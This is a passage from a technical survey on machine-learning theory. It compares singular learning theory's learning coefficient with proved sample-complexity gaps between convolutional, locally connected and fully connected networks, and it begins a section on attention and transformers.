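Defenders of singular learning theory can reply that λ̂ does not require a Bayesian learner. Researchers can estimate it at whatever solution an optimizer reaches. In the one-weight model, if a run ends at w = 1, the local coefficient there is 1/2, which correctly describes the loss around that point. Lau and colleagues used λ̂ to compare training settings for ResNet18. Researchers could also use it to compare the networks that SGD and Muon produce in the experiment with 49 pairings.

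Such measurements describe the outcome of training but do not predict it. We cannot predict where a run starting at w = 0.9 will end just by knowing that the two solutions of the one-weight model have coefficients of 1/4 and 1/2. We need the slope of the loss along the path and, for a real network, also the optimizer's update rule. The free energy could replace this calculation only if the optimizer sampled from something close to the posterior.

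Even after training, λ̂ does not determine the network's test error, which is the same for both of these solutions. Forecasting the effect of a new optimizer would require a rule that predicts λ̂ before training from the optimizer's settings, and a tested relation between λ̂ and the error of a single trained network.

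## Why convolution helps on images

An architecture's effect is sometimes easier to predict than an optimizer's. Theorists have proved how many fewer examples convolutional networks need on certain simple tasks, but *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes the overall explanation as still incomplete.

### Locality, weight sharing and pooling

A convolutional network differs from a fully connected one in two ways. Each hidden unit receives input from only a small patch of the image (locality), and units at different positions apply the same weights, called a filter, to their patches (weight sharing). Researchers use locally connected networks, which have locality without weight sharing, to separate the two effects.

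For a 32 × 32 greyscale image, a fully connected first layer with one unit per pixel has 1,048,576 weights. With the same number of units and 3 × 3 patches that wrap around at the edges, a locally connected layer has 9,216 weights and a convolutional layer has 9.

Many convolutional networks also use pooling, which averages a filter's outputs over neighbouring positions. Shifting the image shifts the filter's outputs by the same amount. Global pooling, which averages over all positions, therefore gives the same result wherever a pattern appears.

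A wide enough fully connected network can express every function a convolutional network can, so a proof that the fully connected network needs more examples has to take the learning method into account.

### A symmetry of fully connected networks

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, based such a proof on rotations. A rotation here mixes the values of all the pixels, and usually turns a photograph into something that looks like noise. The argument has three steps:

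1. Let A be the matrix of first-layer weights, so that the first layer computes Ax. If we rotate every input x to Ux and replace A with AUᵀ, the first layer's sums stay the same, because AUᵀUx = Ax.
2. A gradient step preserves this relation. If the original network's first-layer gradient is G, the rotated network's is GUᵀ, so the two networks keep giving the same outputs throughout training.
3. If the starting weights are independent Gaussians of equal variance, AUᵀ is as likely a start as A. Training and testing on rotated inputs therefore gives the same distribution of predictions as training and testing on the originals.

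A fully connected network trained in this way is therefore an equivariant learner, which means its predictions do not change when we rotate the training and test inputs together. This holds at any width or depth, and with momentum, a penalty on squared weights or any learning-rate schedule. The argument only requires the first layer to be fully connected, so it also covers networks whose later layers are convolutional.

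A simple task shows why this is a handicap. Each input has d pixels, all 0 except one at a random position, which is +1 or −1. The label is the sign of that pixel. An equivariant learner's prediction can depend on a new input only through that input's inner products with the training inputs. With fewer than d/2 training examples, more than half of new inputs have their nonzero pixel where no training input did. For those inputs, all the inner products are zero whatever the label, so the learner can only guess, and its overall error rate is at least 25 per cent. A network that applies the same weight to every pixel and sums the results can learn the rule from a single example.

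The main theorem gives a larger gap. The inputs are 2d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the label is the sign of

(x₁² + … + x_d²) − (x_{d+1}² + … + x_{2d}²).

For some error rate that does not depend on d, every rotation-equivariant learner needs on the order of d² examples. A two-layer convolutional network can reach any error rate ε with on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) examples, however large d is.

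The lower bound comes from counting rotated targets. Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after any rotation, so an equivariant learner has the same expected error on every rotated version of the target and can learn one only if it can learn them all. Since a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), rotating each pair (xᵢ, x_{d+i}) by 45 degrees turns the target into the sign of u · v, where u and v are the two halves of the rotated input. Rotating v alone then gives the sign of u · Uv for any d × d rotation U. U has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, so the number of clearly different targets grows exponentially with d². Each label provides at most one bit, so finding the right target takes on the order of d² labels.

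A convolutional network can avoid this search by squaring every pixel, adding up the squares in each half of the image and learning a weight for each sum. That requires pooling over exactly the right halves. The target is also unlike most vision tasks, because shifting the image by half its length reverses the label.

A related theorem covers regression with d Gaussian inputs, where the possible targets are weighted sums of the inputs' squares. To guarantee a squared error of at most a fraction ε of the target's mean square, an equivariant learner needs at least (1 − ε)d(d + 3)/2 − 1 examples, while a convolutional network needs at most d. With d = 3,072, the number of inputs in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and ε = 0.5, the equivariant learner needs at least about 2.4 million examples and the convolutional network needs at most 3,072.

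The Adam optimizer scales each weight's step separately, which breaks the rotation symmetry. A network trained with Adam is still equivariant under shuffles that rearrange the pixels of every image in the same way. Li and colleagues studied learners with this weaker symmetry on the task of telling whether two white pixels on a line of d black ones are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. Such a learner needs at least d/10 examples to reach 25 per cent error, or 100 examples if d is 1,000. A convolutional network can learn the task perfectly from nine examples with at least 99 per cent probability.

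### The same bound for Bayesian learning

A Bayesian learner can satisfy the definition of an equivariant learner, which does not involve gradient descent. Suppose that a fully connected network's prior is equally dense at (A, b) and (AUᵀ, b), where b stands for all the weights after the first layer. Independent Gaussian priors of equal variance on the first layer have this property. The weights (AUᵀ, b) give the rotated data the same probability as (A, b) give the original data, so rotating the data changes the posterior only by replacing every A with AUᵀ. Averaging over the new posterior therefore gives the same prediction at Ux as averaging over the original posterior gives at x.

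This Bayesian learner is therefore equivariant, and Li and colleagues' lower bounds apply to it. Singular learning theory describes such learners, so they need on the order of d² examples however degenerate the network's loss is. Even if a fully connected network that could express the target had a learning coefficient λ far below d², the λ/n law could not hold until n was on the order of d².

A prior can avoid the bound by treating some directions in pixel space differently from others. For example, it could favor near-zero values for most first-layer weights outside a small patch. This soft form of locality could greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Such a prior would not change λ, as long as its density stayed positive and finite around the best weights.

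The bound also applies to regression with the rotation-invariant tangent kernels of infinitely wide fully connected networks.

### Separating locality from weight sharing

In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) designed a task closer to finding an object in a photograph. Each image has k patches of d pixels. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by +1 or −1, and the label is that sign. Every pixel also has Gaussian noise of variance σ².

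Learning a pattern of D pixels at this noise level takes about σ²D examples. A fully connected network has to learn the pattern separately for each of the k positions, searching all kd pixels each time. Since each image shows the pattern in only one position, this takes about k · σ²kd examples. A locally connected network also has to learn the pattern k times, but it searches only d pixels each time. A convolutional network learns the pattern once for all positions.

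The table gives the proved bounds without constants and logarithms, and an example with k = d = 100 and σ² = 1.

| Network | Examples needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least σ²k²d | at least 1,000,000 |
| Locally connected | between σ²kd and σ²k(k + d) | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Convolutional | at most σ²(k + d) | at most 200 |

In this example, locality reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 50, and weight sharing reduces it by at least another factor of 50. Lahoti and colleagues think the k in k + d may come from their analysis of gradient descent rather than from the task.

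The lower bounds hold for any learner with the relevant symmetry. The upper bounds are for networks closely matched to the task, with patches that line up exactly with those in the images and an activation function that sets small signals to zero. Objects in photographs, however, vary in size and do not line up with a grid.

### Convolution with fixed features

Convolution also reduces the number of training examples needed when the features stay fixed, which fits the earlier finding that convolutional kernels keep most of convolution's advantage on CIFAR-10. *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (Misiakiewicz and Mei, 2021) calculates this reduction for images of d pixels in a ring, where each pixel is +1 or −1. The target is a polynomial of degree ℓ that does not change when the image shifts, and each of its terms involves pixels from a single patch of q pixels.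 The example uses d = 1,000, q = 10 and ℓ = 3, with local pooling over ω = 10 positions.

| Tangent kernel | Examples needed, ignoring constants | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | d^ℓ | 1,000,000,000 |
| Image-sized filters, global pooling | d^(ℓ−1) | 1,000,000 |
| Small filters, no pooling | d · q^(ℓ−1) | 100,000 |
| Small filters, local pooling | d · q^(ℓ−1)/ω | 10,000 |
| Small filters, global pooling | q^(ℓ−1) | 100 |

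Each kernel divides a fixed total weight among a set of functions, and these numbers are roughly the sizes of those sets. There are on the order of d³ products of three pixels, but only about dq² if all three pixels must lie in one patch. Global pooling combines the d shifted copies of each product into one function. Locality doesn't reduce the number of functions for a target of degree 1, because a single pixel always lies within a patch.

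Sharing the filters does not help without pooling, because the kernel compares each patch of one image only with the patch at the same position in the other, as a locally connected network's kernel does. With global pooling, the kernel compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other.

These constraints can also increase the approximation error. A kernel with small filters and one layer can fit only sums of functions of single patches, so it cannot learn the product of two distant pixels, however much data it is given. Local pooling also makes it harder to learn functions that change when the image shifts slightly.

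In *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021) calculated how fast the error falls as the number of examples n grows. For targets that are sums of functions of small patches, the error is proportional to n^(−α/s), where s is the kernel's filter size and α measures the smoothness of the target. If α = 1, halving the error takes 2^s times as many examples, which is 8 times as many for three-pixel filters and 512 times as many for a fully connected kernel on nine pixels. Weight sharing with pooling leaves the exponent unchanged and divides the number of examples needed by the number of patches.

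The derivation is partly heuristic, but it agreed closely with numerical experiments. The error of local kernels also fell faster with smaller filters on CIFAR-10. Favero and colleagues conclude that locality is the main source of the convolutional advantage, but this conclusion is about the rate of improvement. In an image with 1,000 patches, weight sharing would still reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of 1,000, which may matter more than the exponent at realistic dataset sizes.

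### Correlated positions

Nearby parts of a photograph tend to look alike, but most of these calculations assume independent pixels or patches. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, studied correlated positions. Their target is a small convolutional network with P positions and many features at each position. They derived equations that exactly describe how convolutional and locally connected networks learn this target when SGD uses each example once.

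If the P positions are uncorrelated, the locally connected network goes through the same sequence of errors as the convolutional one but takes exactly P times as many steps. The convolutional network learns faster because every example updates its shared filter from all P positions.

Correlated inputs can reverse this advantage. When the labels are noisy, SGD keeps moving the filters around the correct solution, so the error levels off above zero. A convolutional network repeats the same filter error at every position, and these errors add up when the inputs are correlated, while the filter errors in a locally connected network are independent and tend to cancel. For six positions with a correlation of 0.5 and target weights of variance 1, their formula gives the convolutional network a final error about 3.2 times that of the locally connected network at the same small learning rate.

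When each network uses its best constant learning rate, the locally connected one does better after short training, especially if the correlation is strong, and the convolutional one does better after long training. These results assume Gaussian inputs and equal correlation between all positions. In photographs the correlation falls with distance, so the training time after which the convolutional network does better could be different.

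Locality matters less here than in Lahoti and colleagues' task. If the convolutional network's filter covers more positions than the target's filter, the number of examples needed rises only from order D to order D log D, where D is the number of features per position.

### Depth and compositional data

The tasks so far involve patterns of a single size, but a face in a photograph consists of eyes and a mouth, which consist of edges. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, created artificial data with this kind of structure, which they call the random hierarchy model. It generates each input from its label as follows:

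1. Replace the label with a group of s high-level features, chosen at random from m groups that all stand for that label.
2. Replace each of those features with a group of s lower-level features, chosen from the m groups that stand for it.
3. Continue until there have been L rounds of replacement.

The m groups that stand for the same feature are synonyms, since swapping one for another never changes the label. The researchers choose each feature's synonyms at random once per dataset, and no group stands for two features.

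With s = 2, L = 3, m = 8, eight classes and eight features at each level, each input has eight symbols, and there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. In experiments, deep networks needed about c · m^L examples, where c is the number of classes. The formula gives 4,096 examples for these settings. Two-layer fully connected networks, tested on a hierarchy of two levels, needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs.

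Deep networks can learn from so few examples because synonymous groups of symbols occur equally often within any given class. With about c · m^L examples, the network can distinguish these frequencies from random variation and learn to represent synonyms in the same way. This in effect replaces each group of s symbols with one, and the network can repeat the process at the next level. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations between groups and classes, even deep convolutional networks that matched the hierarchy did little better than guessing.

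Lazy training also failed in these experiments because deep networks with fixed features needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy. The fixed-kernel calculations above therefore do not account for this benefit of depth.

The model explains less about convolution. Deep fully connected and convolutional networks gave similar results. In a simplified analysis of one training step, weight sharing did not reduce the number of examples needed, because averaging over positions weakened the signal and the noise equally.

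For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues take L = 3 and m between 5 and 15, which gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, similar to the number modern networks need. The match is weak support for the model because L and m are guesses and the range is wide.

### Predicting the images a network generates

Locality and weight sharing also affect what image generators produce. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an image. At each step, a network estimates which change would make the image more probable. With a finite training set, the ideal estimate pulls the image towards every training image, in proportion to the probability that the current noisy image came from it. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains that a model that followed this estimate exactly would only reproduce its training images, whereas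 trained models also generate new ones.

Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate a network can make if it is constrained to be local and translation equivariant. Locality means that the change to a pixel depends only on nearby pixels, so different parts of the picture can move towards different training images. Translation equivariance, which comes from weight sharing, means that shifting the input shifts the output, so a patch can also come from a different position in a training image. Equivariance alone would allow only shifted copies of the training images. With both constraints, the result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

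They used this formula to predict individual images and compared them with the outputs of trained convolutional networks, measuring the fit by r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. For the best-predicted architecture on each of four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a set of faces, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96. For a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of the image, it was about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. The formula also reproduces a well-known fault of diffusion models, which can generate images with the wrong number of limbs because the last steps are too local.

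No other result in this section predicts a network's behaviour in such detail. Kamb and Ganguli had to calibrate the size of the neighbourhood at each step, however, so it is not a pure forecast. The locality may also come partly from the images. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) cites a paper whose title attributes locality to data statistics.

### More data and shuffled pixels

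With enough data, fully connected networks can nearly match convolutional networks on some tasks. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained large fully connected networks with modern methods. They first pretrained some of these networks on ImageNet-21k, a set of about 12 million labelled images. They also used altered images, which are random crops, flips and blends of the training images.

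| Network and training | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, original images only | 58.1 | 8.7 |
| Fully connected, altered images | 75.4 | 31.7 |
| Larger fully connected, altered images and pretraining | 94.2 | 43.3 |
| ResNet18 (convolutional), altered images | 93.2 | 69.7 |

On CIFAR-10, pretraining closed the gap between fully connected and convolutional networks, but only with millions of extra images that the convolutional network was not trained on. On ImageNet, a large gap remained, although the fully connected networks' lower image resolution may explain part of it.

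These results are compatible with the symmetry bound. The network learns from crops that a shifted object keeps its label, and a shift depends on how the pixels are arranged, so training on crops is no longer equivariant under rotations. Pretraining also breaks the symmetry, because the network starts the new task with weights that already reflect the layout of images. In both cases, the network gets from data some of the information that convolution builds in. Fully connected networks can develop local filters during training, according to work by Ingrosso and Goldt that Mori and Weber cite.

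Bachmann and colleagues also found that larger batches improved generalization in fully connected networks, whereas convolutional networks usually do better with smaller ones. Therefore, an implicit bias found in one architecture may not carry over to the other.

Convolution depends heavily on how pixels are arranged. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network trained without data augmentation, but Bachmann and colleagues note that it severely harms a convolutional network's performance. In the task with two white pixels, both always fit within a filter three pixels wide before the shuffle. Afterwards, in an image of 1,000 pixels, a given pair has about a 0.4 per cent chance of fitting within one filter. The shuffle preserves the information in the images and the number of weights in the network, so neither can explain the convolutional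 advantage.

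## Learning coefficients of convolutional networks

The learning coefficient λ depends on the data, unlike the number of weights, so it might be a more reliable guide to which architecture will generalize better. For linear networks, we can calculate λ exactly and check how well it ranks architectures.

### A linear example

Suppose each input is a ring of 64 numbers that vary independently with variance 1. The answer is another ring of 64 numbers, each the average of the nine input numbers centred on its position, plus noise of variance 1. Apart from the noise, this rule is a circular convolution with a nine-weight filter. The convolution has full rank, so one could recover the input from the answer if there were no noise.

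| Model | Weights | λ | Examples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 9 | 4.5 | 450 |
| Locally connected | 576 | 288 | 28,800 |
| Fully connected, one layer | 4,096 | 2,048 | 204,800 |
| Fully connected, two layers of width 64 | 8,192 | 2,048 | 204,800 |

All four models can express the rule, so a Bayesian learner's error is about λ/n. This approximation is good even at moderate sample sizes. For example, with Gaussian inputs, least squares in the one-layer fully connected model has an error of exactly 2,048/(n − 65), which is only 7 per cent above 2,048/n at 1,000 examples.

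The learning coefficient therefore ranks the architectures correctly. But the three one-layer models are regular, so their λ is half the number of weights, and the Bayesian information criterion would rank them in the same order. Locality divides λ by about 7, and weight sharing divides it by another 64.

Only the two-layer network is singular. Multiplying its first layer by any invertible matrix and its second layer by the inverse leaves the function unchanged, which makes 4,096 of its 8,192 directions flat. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives a formula for linear networks of any depth. If the true matrix has rank r and at least one layer, counting the input and output, has width r, then

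λ = (r(M + N) − r²)/2

for M inputs and N outputs. With r = M = N = 64, this is 2,048. Adding layers or widening the hidden ones does not change it.

The degeneracy offsets the second layer's extra parameters, but it does not help the network learn convolutions in particular. λ would also be 2,048 for a random full-rank matrix with no spatial pattern. Low rank is the only structure in the target that lowers λ here, and a convolution with a short filter cannot have low rank. A circular convolution multiplies each of the signal's 64 frequencies by a number, and with a nine-weight filter at most eight of these numbers can be zero. With eight zeros, the rank is 56 and λ is 2,040. This fits the earlier symmetry argument that a fully connected Bayesian learner with a rotation-invariant prior learns a convolution no faster than a rotated version of it.

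Estimates of λ would be accurate enough to give the same ranking. Lakkapragada estimated λ in two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs and 100 outputs. A curve fitted to these estimates gives about 4,440 at full rank, 11 per cent below the theoretical value of 5,000.

The ranking assumes Bayesian learning. Correlations between inputs would not change any λ in the table unless some inputs were exact linear combinations of others. But Mori and Weber found that with correlated inputs and noisy labels, a convolutional network can have a larger error than a locally connected one when both are trained with SGD.

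### When the target is not quite a convolution

Now add one stray connection of strength 0.14 to the true rule, from an input to an output outside the filter's reach. No nine-weight convolution can reproduce it, so the convolutional model has an approximation error of 0.14²/2, or about 0.01. The expected errors are

- convolutional: 0.01 + 4.5/n
- fully connected: 2,048/n

With 10,000 examples, the convolutional model has an error of 0.0105 and the fully connected one 0.205. Their errors are equal at about 204,000 examples. With a million, the fully connected model has the lower error, 0.002 compared with 0.01, although neither model's λ has changed.

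As in the earlier example with a simple region and an accurate one, someone choosing between the models by free energy would switch much later, at roughly 3 million examples.

A more extreme case is to shuffle the positions of all the inputs and answers in the same random way. The fully connected model still has λ = 2,048 and no approximation error. The convolutional model still has λ = 4.5, but its approximation error is now about 3, because the nine inputs that matter for each output are scattered around the ring. With this error, the fully connected model overtakes it after about 700 examples.

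### Bounds for ReLU networks

The exact value of λ is known for few nonlinear networks, but upper bounds are available. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection*, studied ReLU networks with 3 × 3 filters, global pooling and fully connected layers at the end. They assume that a smaller network of the same kind generated the data, and ask how much the learner's extra filters and layers add to λ.

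Surplus filters do not increase the bound on the learning coefficient. If a filter's weights and bias are sufficiently negative, the ReLU always outputs zero. Many settings of the weights and bias achieve this, so the data do not have to determine them precisely.

Surplus layers are different because the signal has to pass through them. In a plain network, a surplus layer must copy its input, so each filter needs a 1 at its centre and zeros elsewhere. If the last convolutional layer of the generating network has H filters, copying its output fixes 9H² filter weights and H constants. Each surplus layer therefore adds (9H² + H)/2 to the bound, which is 19 for H = 2 and 18,464 for H = 64. With skip connections (also called residual connections), the signal can bypass a surplus layer, so the layer can switch off completely and add nothing to the bound.

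Nagayasu and Watanabe tested this on 4 × 4 images in two classes. The generating network had two filters and 26 weights, including the added constants, which gives a bound of 13. The learners had four filters per layer and up to two surplus layers. They sampled each posterior with Langevin dynamics, a method that adds noise to gradient steps, and averaged the predictions of 1,000 samples. They repeated this ten times and multiplied the average test error by n, which should give approximately λ.

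| Surplus layers | Skip connections | Half the number of weights | Bound on λ | n × measured error (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 25 | 13 | 16.0 (1.9) |
| 1 | no | 99 | 32 | 10.0 (0.9) |
| 2 | no | 173 | 51 | 58.4 (2.3) |
| 1 | yes | 99 | 13 | 11.4 (2.3) |
| 2 | yes | 173 | 13 | 15.6 (1.2) |

Every measured value is below half the number of weights, and most are far below it. With skip connections, the values stay low as layers are added. However, three of the five exceed the bound, one by more than three standard errors. Without skip connections, the error also falls with the first surplus layer and then rises almost sixfold with the second.

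Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute these deviations to the sampling, since Langevin dynamics can take a very long time to explore a posterior over many weights. This is plausible, but they did not test it with longer runs. They also don't report how many training examples they used, so the training set may have been too small for the λ/n law to hold.

The bound of 13 can also be tightened. With two classes, only the difference between the two outputs matters, which removes three weights from the count. Scaling up a filter while scaling down its output weights has no effect either, which removes one more weight per filter. That leaves 21 weights and a bound of 10.5, so the measured 16.0 in the first row is even harder to reconcile with the theory.

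Nagayasu and Watanabe had studied fully connected networks in an earlier paper, *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023), where the bound is half the number of weights in the generating network, however many layers the learner has. They explain that one fully connected layer can take over a linear transformation from another, while convolutional layers generally cannot. Without skip connections, extra layers therefore raise the bound for a convolutional network but not for a fully connected one.

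The fully connected bound is still much higher on the same data. Without weight sharing, the generating network needs a separate unit for each filter at each of the 16 positions. These 32 units and the output layer have 610 weights, which gives a bound of 305, compared with 13 for the convolutional network.

But comparing upper bounds does not prove a ranking, because the true λ of the fully connected network could be far below 305. Ruling that out requires a lower bound. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that the local learning coefficient is at least half the number of directions in which the expected loss curves upward at a local minimum. In the two-layer linear network, the loss curves upward in 4,096 directions at every solution, so λ is at least 2,048, which is its exact value. The proof requires an analytic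 loss, so it does not directly cover ReLU networks.

### Convolutional networks that are barely singular

Some convolutional networks have almost no degeneracy. *On the Geometry and Optimization of Polynomial Convolutional Networks* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn, 2025) studies networks with one filter per layer and a power such as x³ as the activation function. It proves that almost every function such a network can express comes from a single setting of the weights, apart from rescaling. With x³, for example, doubling the first filter and dividing the second by 8 leaves the function unchanged.

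In *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025), the same researchers replaced the power with a typical high-degree polynomial that is zero at zero, which also removes the rescaling. They proved that every small change to the weights then changes the function to first order, except where the network computes the zero function.

In Watanabe's terms, such a network is regular at every nonzero target it can express. If the inputs vary enough, λ is therefore half the number of weights. A network with three layers of nine weights each has λ = 13.5, even if a much smaller network could compute the target.

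For example, in a network with two layers of two-weight filters, the filters (0, a) and (b, 0) compute the same function as (a, 0) and (0, b), because a shift in one layer can replace a shift in the other. This function needs only two nonzero weights, but no continuous path of equivalent settings connects the two solutions. The loss curves in all four directions at both solutions, so λ = 2.

Fully connected networks with such activations are also regular for most functions they can express. They become singular when the target needs fewer units than the network has. A network with 64 inputs, 64 hidden units and 64 outputs has 8,192 weights, and λ is 4,096 for a typical target that needs every unit. If the target needs only 32 units, the other 32 can have output weights of zero. Their 2,048 input weights then have no effect, so λ is at most 3,072.

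Unused units also affect training. A wide fully connected network can stop at a solution of a narrower one, as in saddle-to-saddle training, for instance when all the weights into and out of a unit are zero and so have no gradient. Shahverdi and colleagues proved that such stopping points exist for a substantial share of possible datasets.

In their convolutional networks, gradient descent can change a filter weight that is zero, because the weight still multiplies an input that is usually nonzero. They proved that, except for the zero function, smaller networks of this kind give gradient descent a resting point for only a negligible share of datasets. They also cite an experiment in which convolutional networks learned well from starting weights that were almost all zero.

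Shahverdi and colleagues call some functions of these convolutional networks "singular", whereas Watanabe uses the word for settings of the weights. A function is singular in their sense if the set of all expressible functions is not smooth at that function, for instance because the set has a cusp or crosses itself there.

Neither kind of singularity implies the other. The model f(x) = ab·x is singular in Watanabe's sense at a = b = 0, but the functions it can express form a straight line, which is smooth everywhere. The model f(x) = (t² − 1)x₁ + t(t² − 1)x₂ has one weight, t, and is regular in Watanabe's sense, but its functions form a curve that crosses itself at the zero function, reached at both t = 1 and t = −1. If the true function is zero, λ is 1/2 at both solutions, as in any regular model with one weight. The singular functions of the convolutional networks are also crossings, like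 the pair of shifted filters above, and do not lower λ.

An architecture can therefore generalize better while being less singular. In the linear example, the convolutional model has the highest λ possible for its number of weights, while the two-layer network has half the maximum for its own number of weights. The two-layer network still needs 455 times as many examples, because the data must determine 4,096 directions instead of nine. Shahverdi and colleagues likewise associate the efficiency of convolutional networks with the low dimension of the set of functions they can express, a dimension that grows only linearly with depth.

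These theorems apply only partly to practical networks. When a layer has many filters, some can go unused, which brings back the kind of degeneracy that Nagayasu and Watanabe's bounds rely on. ReLU is not a polynomial, and Shahverdi and colleagues only sketch how to extend some of their results to other activation functions. They also do not determine which resting points are minima and which are saddles.

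### Estimates for different architectures on the same data

The direct test would be to train a convolutional and a fully connected network on the same images and compare both λ̂ and test error. No one seems to have published this. In December 2025, Lakkapragada still listed as future work a related comparison of λ̂ between a large memorizing network and a compact generalizing one on a task such as image classification.

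The closest data come from *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025), which estimated λ̂ for many networks while testing a theory of how SGD moves through weight space. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, λ̂ was 72 for ResNet18, 74 for ResNet34 and 160 for VGG16, an older convolutional design. On 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, λ̂ rose from 2.6 to 16.2 as plain convolutional networks grew from about 1,200 to 373,000 weights. The largest residual network, with 873,000 weights, had a λ̂ of 37.7.

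They also trained fully connected networks of many shapes on MNIST. Two of them had 125,568 weights each, but λ̂ was 31.4 for the four-layer network and 73.4 for the ten-layer one. So λ̂ can differ between designs with the same number of weights. However, they do not report test errors alongside these estimates or compare convolutional and fully connected networks on the same dataset.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker compare optimizers on MNIST. Averaged over many training settings, networks trained with Adam had a lower λ̂ than those trained with SGD (3.1 against 12.5) but also a lower test accuracy (90.4 against 94.1 per cent). Within both groups, however, λ̂ varied widely. The two authors suggest that λ̂ describes the geometry that matters for SGD, and that Adam changes this geometry by rescaling the steps.

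We can also compare λ̂/n with the actual test loss. Their main MNIST experiments used 5,000 training images. If the comparison of optimizers did too, λ̂/n for the SGD networks is 0.0025. These networks misclassified 5.9 per cent of test images. When a network misclassifies an image, it has given the correct digit a probability of less than one half, so its log loss on that image is at least 0.69. The average test loss was therefore at least 0.041, about 16 times λ̂/n. Very little of this loss is unavoidable noise, since people can read nearly all of these digits. Most of it must come from something other than the λ̂/n term, such as solutions that fit the training images but have a higher loss on new ones.

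Comparing λ̂ across architectures also faces the calibration problem that Lau and colleagues noted for ResNet18. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) relies only on the order of the estimates when comparing parts of a transformer. Between architectures, even the order could be wrong, because sampling with the same settings may work well for one network and poorly for another. Hennick and De Baerdemacker used the same settings for all their networks, and note that the estimates are sensitive to batch size.

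There is some theory to connect the local learning coefficient with networks trained in the usual way. Muta and Imaizumi consider the functions that a network can express with weights near a best solution. They bound the number of functions needed to approximate all of these to within a tolerance τ by

(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ),

where C and ρ are positive constants. In classical theory, a smaller number of this kind guarantees a smaller gap between training and test error. But the bound holds only for tolerances above ρ, and both constants can differ between architectures, so the network with the lower λ need not have the better guarantee.

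Researchers could calibrate the estimates on networks whose λ is known. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest doing this with their exact values for two-weight models. The one-filter polynomial networks would also be useful because they are convolutional, can have any number of layers, and have a λ equal to half their number of weights.

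## Attention and transformers

A convolutional filter detects patterns among nearby pixels. In text, the word that determines a prediction may be hundreds of words away, and its position varies between passages. For each position, an attention layer combines information from other positions, using weights that depend on content. A transformer stacks attention layers, usually alternating them with small fully connected networks that act on each position separately.

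The input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. The score between two positions is the inner product of one's query with the other's key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that are proportional to e^score and sum to 1, and the output at a position is the weighted average of all the values. If one of 100 positions has a score of 10 and the rest have 0, it gets 99.6 per cent of the weight. With 10,000 positions, the same share requires a score of 14.6, so the score needed to single out one position grows only as the logarithm of the length. Most layers have several heads, which do this in parallel with separate parameters.

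### Sequence length and the number of examples

In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021), Edelman, Goel and colleagues proved that the number of examples an attention network needs grows only logarithmically with the sequence length T. Their bound assumes limits on the size of the weights and of each token's vector. Like Muta and Imaizumi's bound, it comes from counting the functions needed to approximate everything the network can express. T has little effect because the output is an average over the tokens. If no attention score changes by more than δ, the output changes by at most a constant times δ, however many tokens there are.

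The vectors that mark each token's position must stay fixed. If training can change them freely, the bound may grow in proportion to T. The bound can also grow exponentially with the number of layers unless the weights are small.

These networks can express any function that depends on only a few of its many inputs. Attention picks out the s relevant inputs, and the fully connected part computes the function, which may take about 2^s weights. The guarantee is therefore useful only when s is small.

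Edelman and colleagues tested how the number of training examples a transformer needs grows with input length. They used strings of T random bits, each labelled 1 only if the bits at three hidden positions were all 1. For T = 400, there are about 10.6 million ways to choose the three positions. Each label gives at most one bit of information, so any learner needs at least 24 examples to identify them. In their sample runs, a transformer overfitted with 100 examples and found the rule with 200. The number of examples needed grew more slowly than T.

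This does not show that attention beats other designs, because the diagonal linear network with small starting weights also needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Showing an advantage requires a lower bound on the number of examples the other design needs.

### When the input says where to look

Two papers prove such lower bounds for tasks in which the input contains pointers to the relevant tokens. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies a task whose answer is the average of q out of T tokens, each a vector of d random numbers. It proves that gradient descent from zero weights trains a one-layer transformer with width of order d + q log T to solve this task. A fully connected network with fewer than Td units in its first layer cannot represent the rule exactly.

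The title's "cannot" is stronger than the bound. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, T = 200, q = 3 and d = 5, so a fully connected network needs 1,000 first-layer units. The proof shows only that a narrower network's error is at least 0.0017, whereas always answering zero gives an error of 1.67. The theorem also concerns width and assumes unlimited data, and they leave open how many examples are needed.

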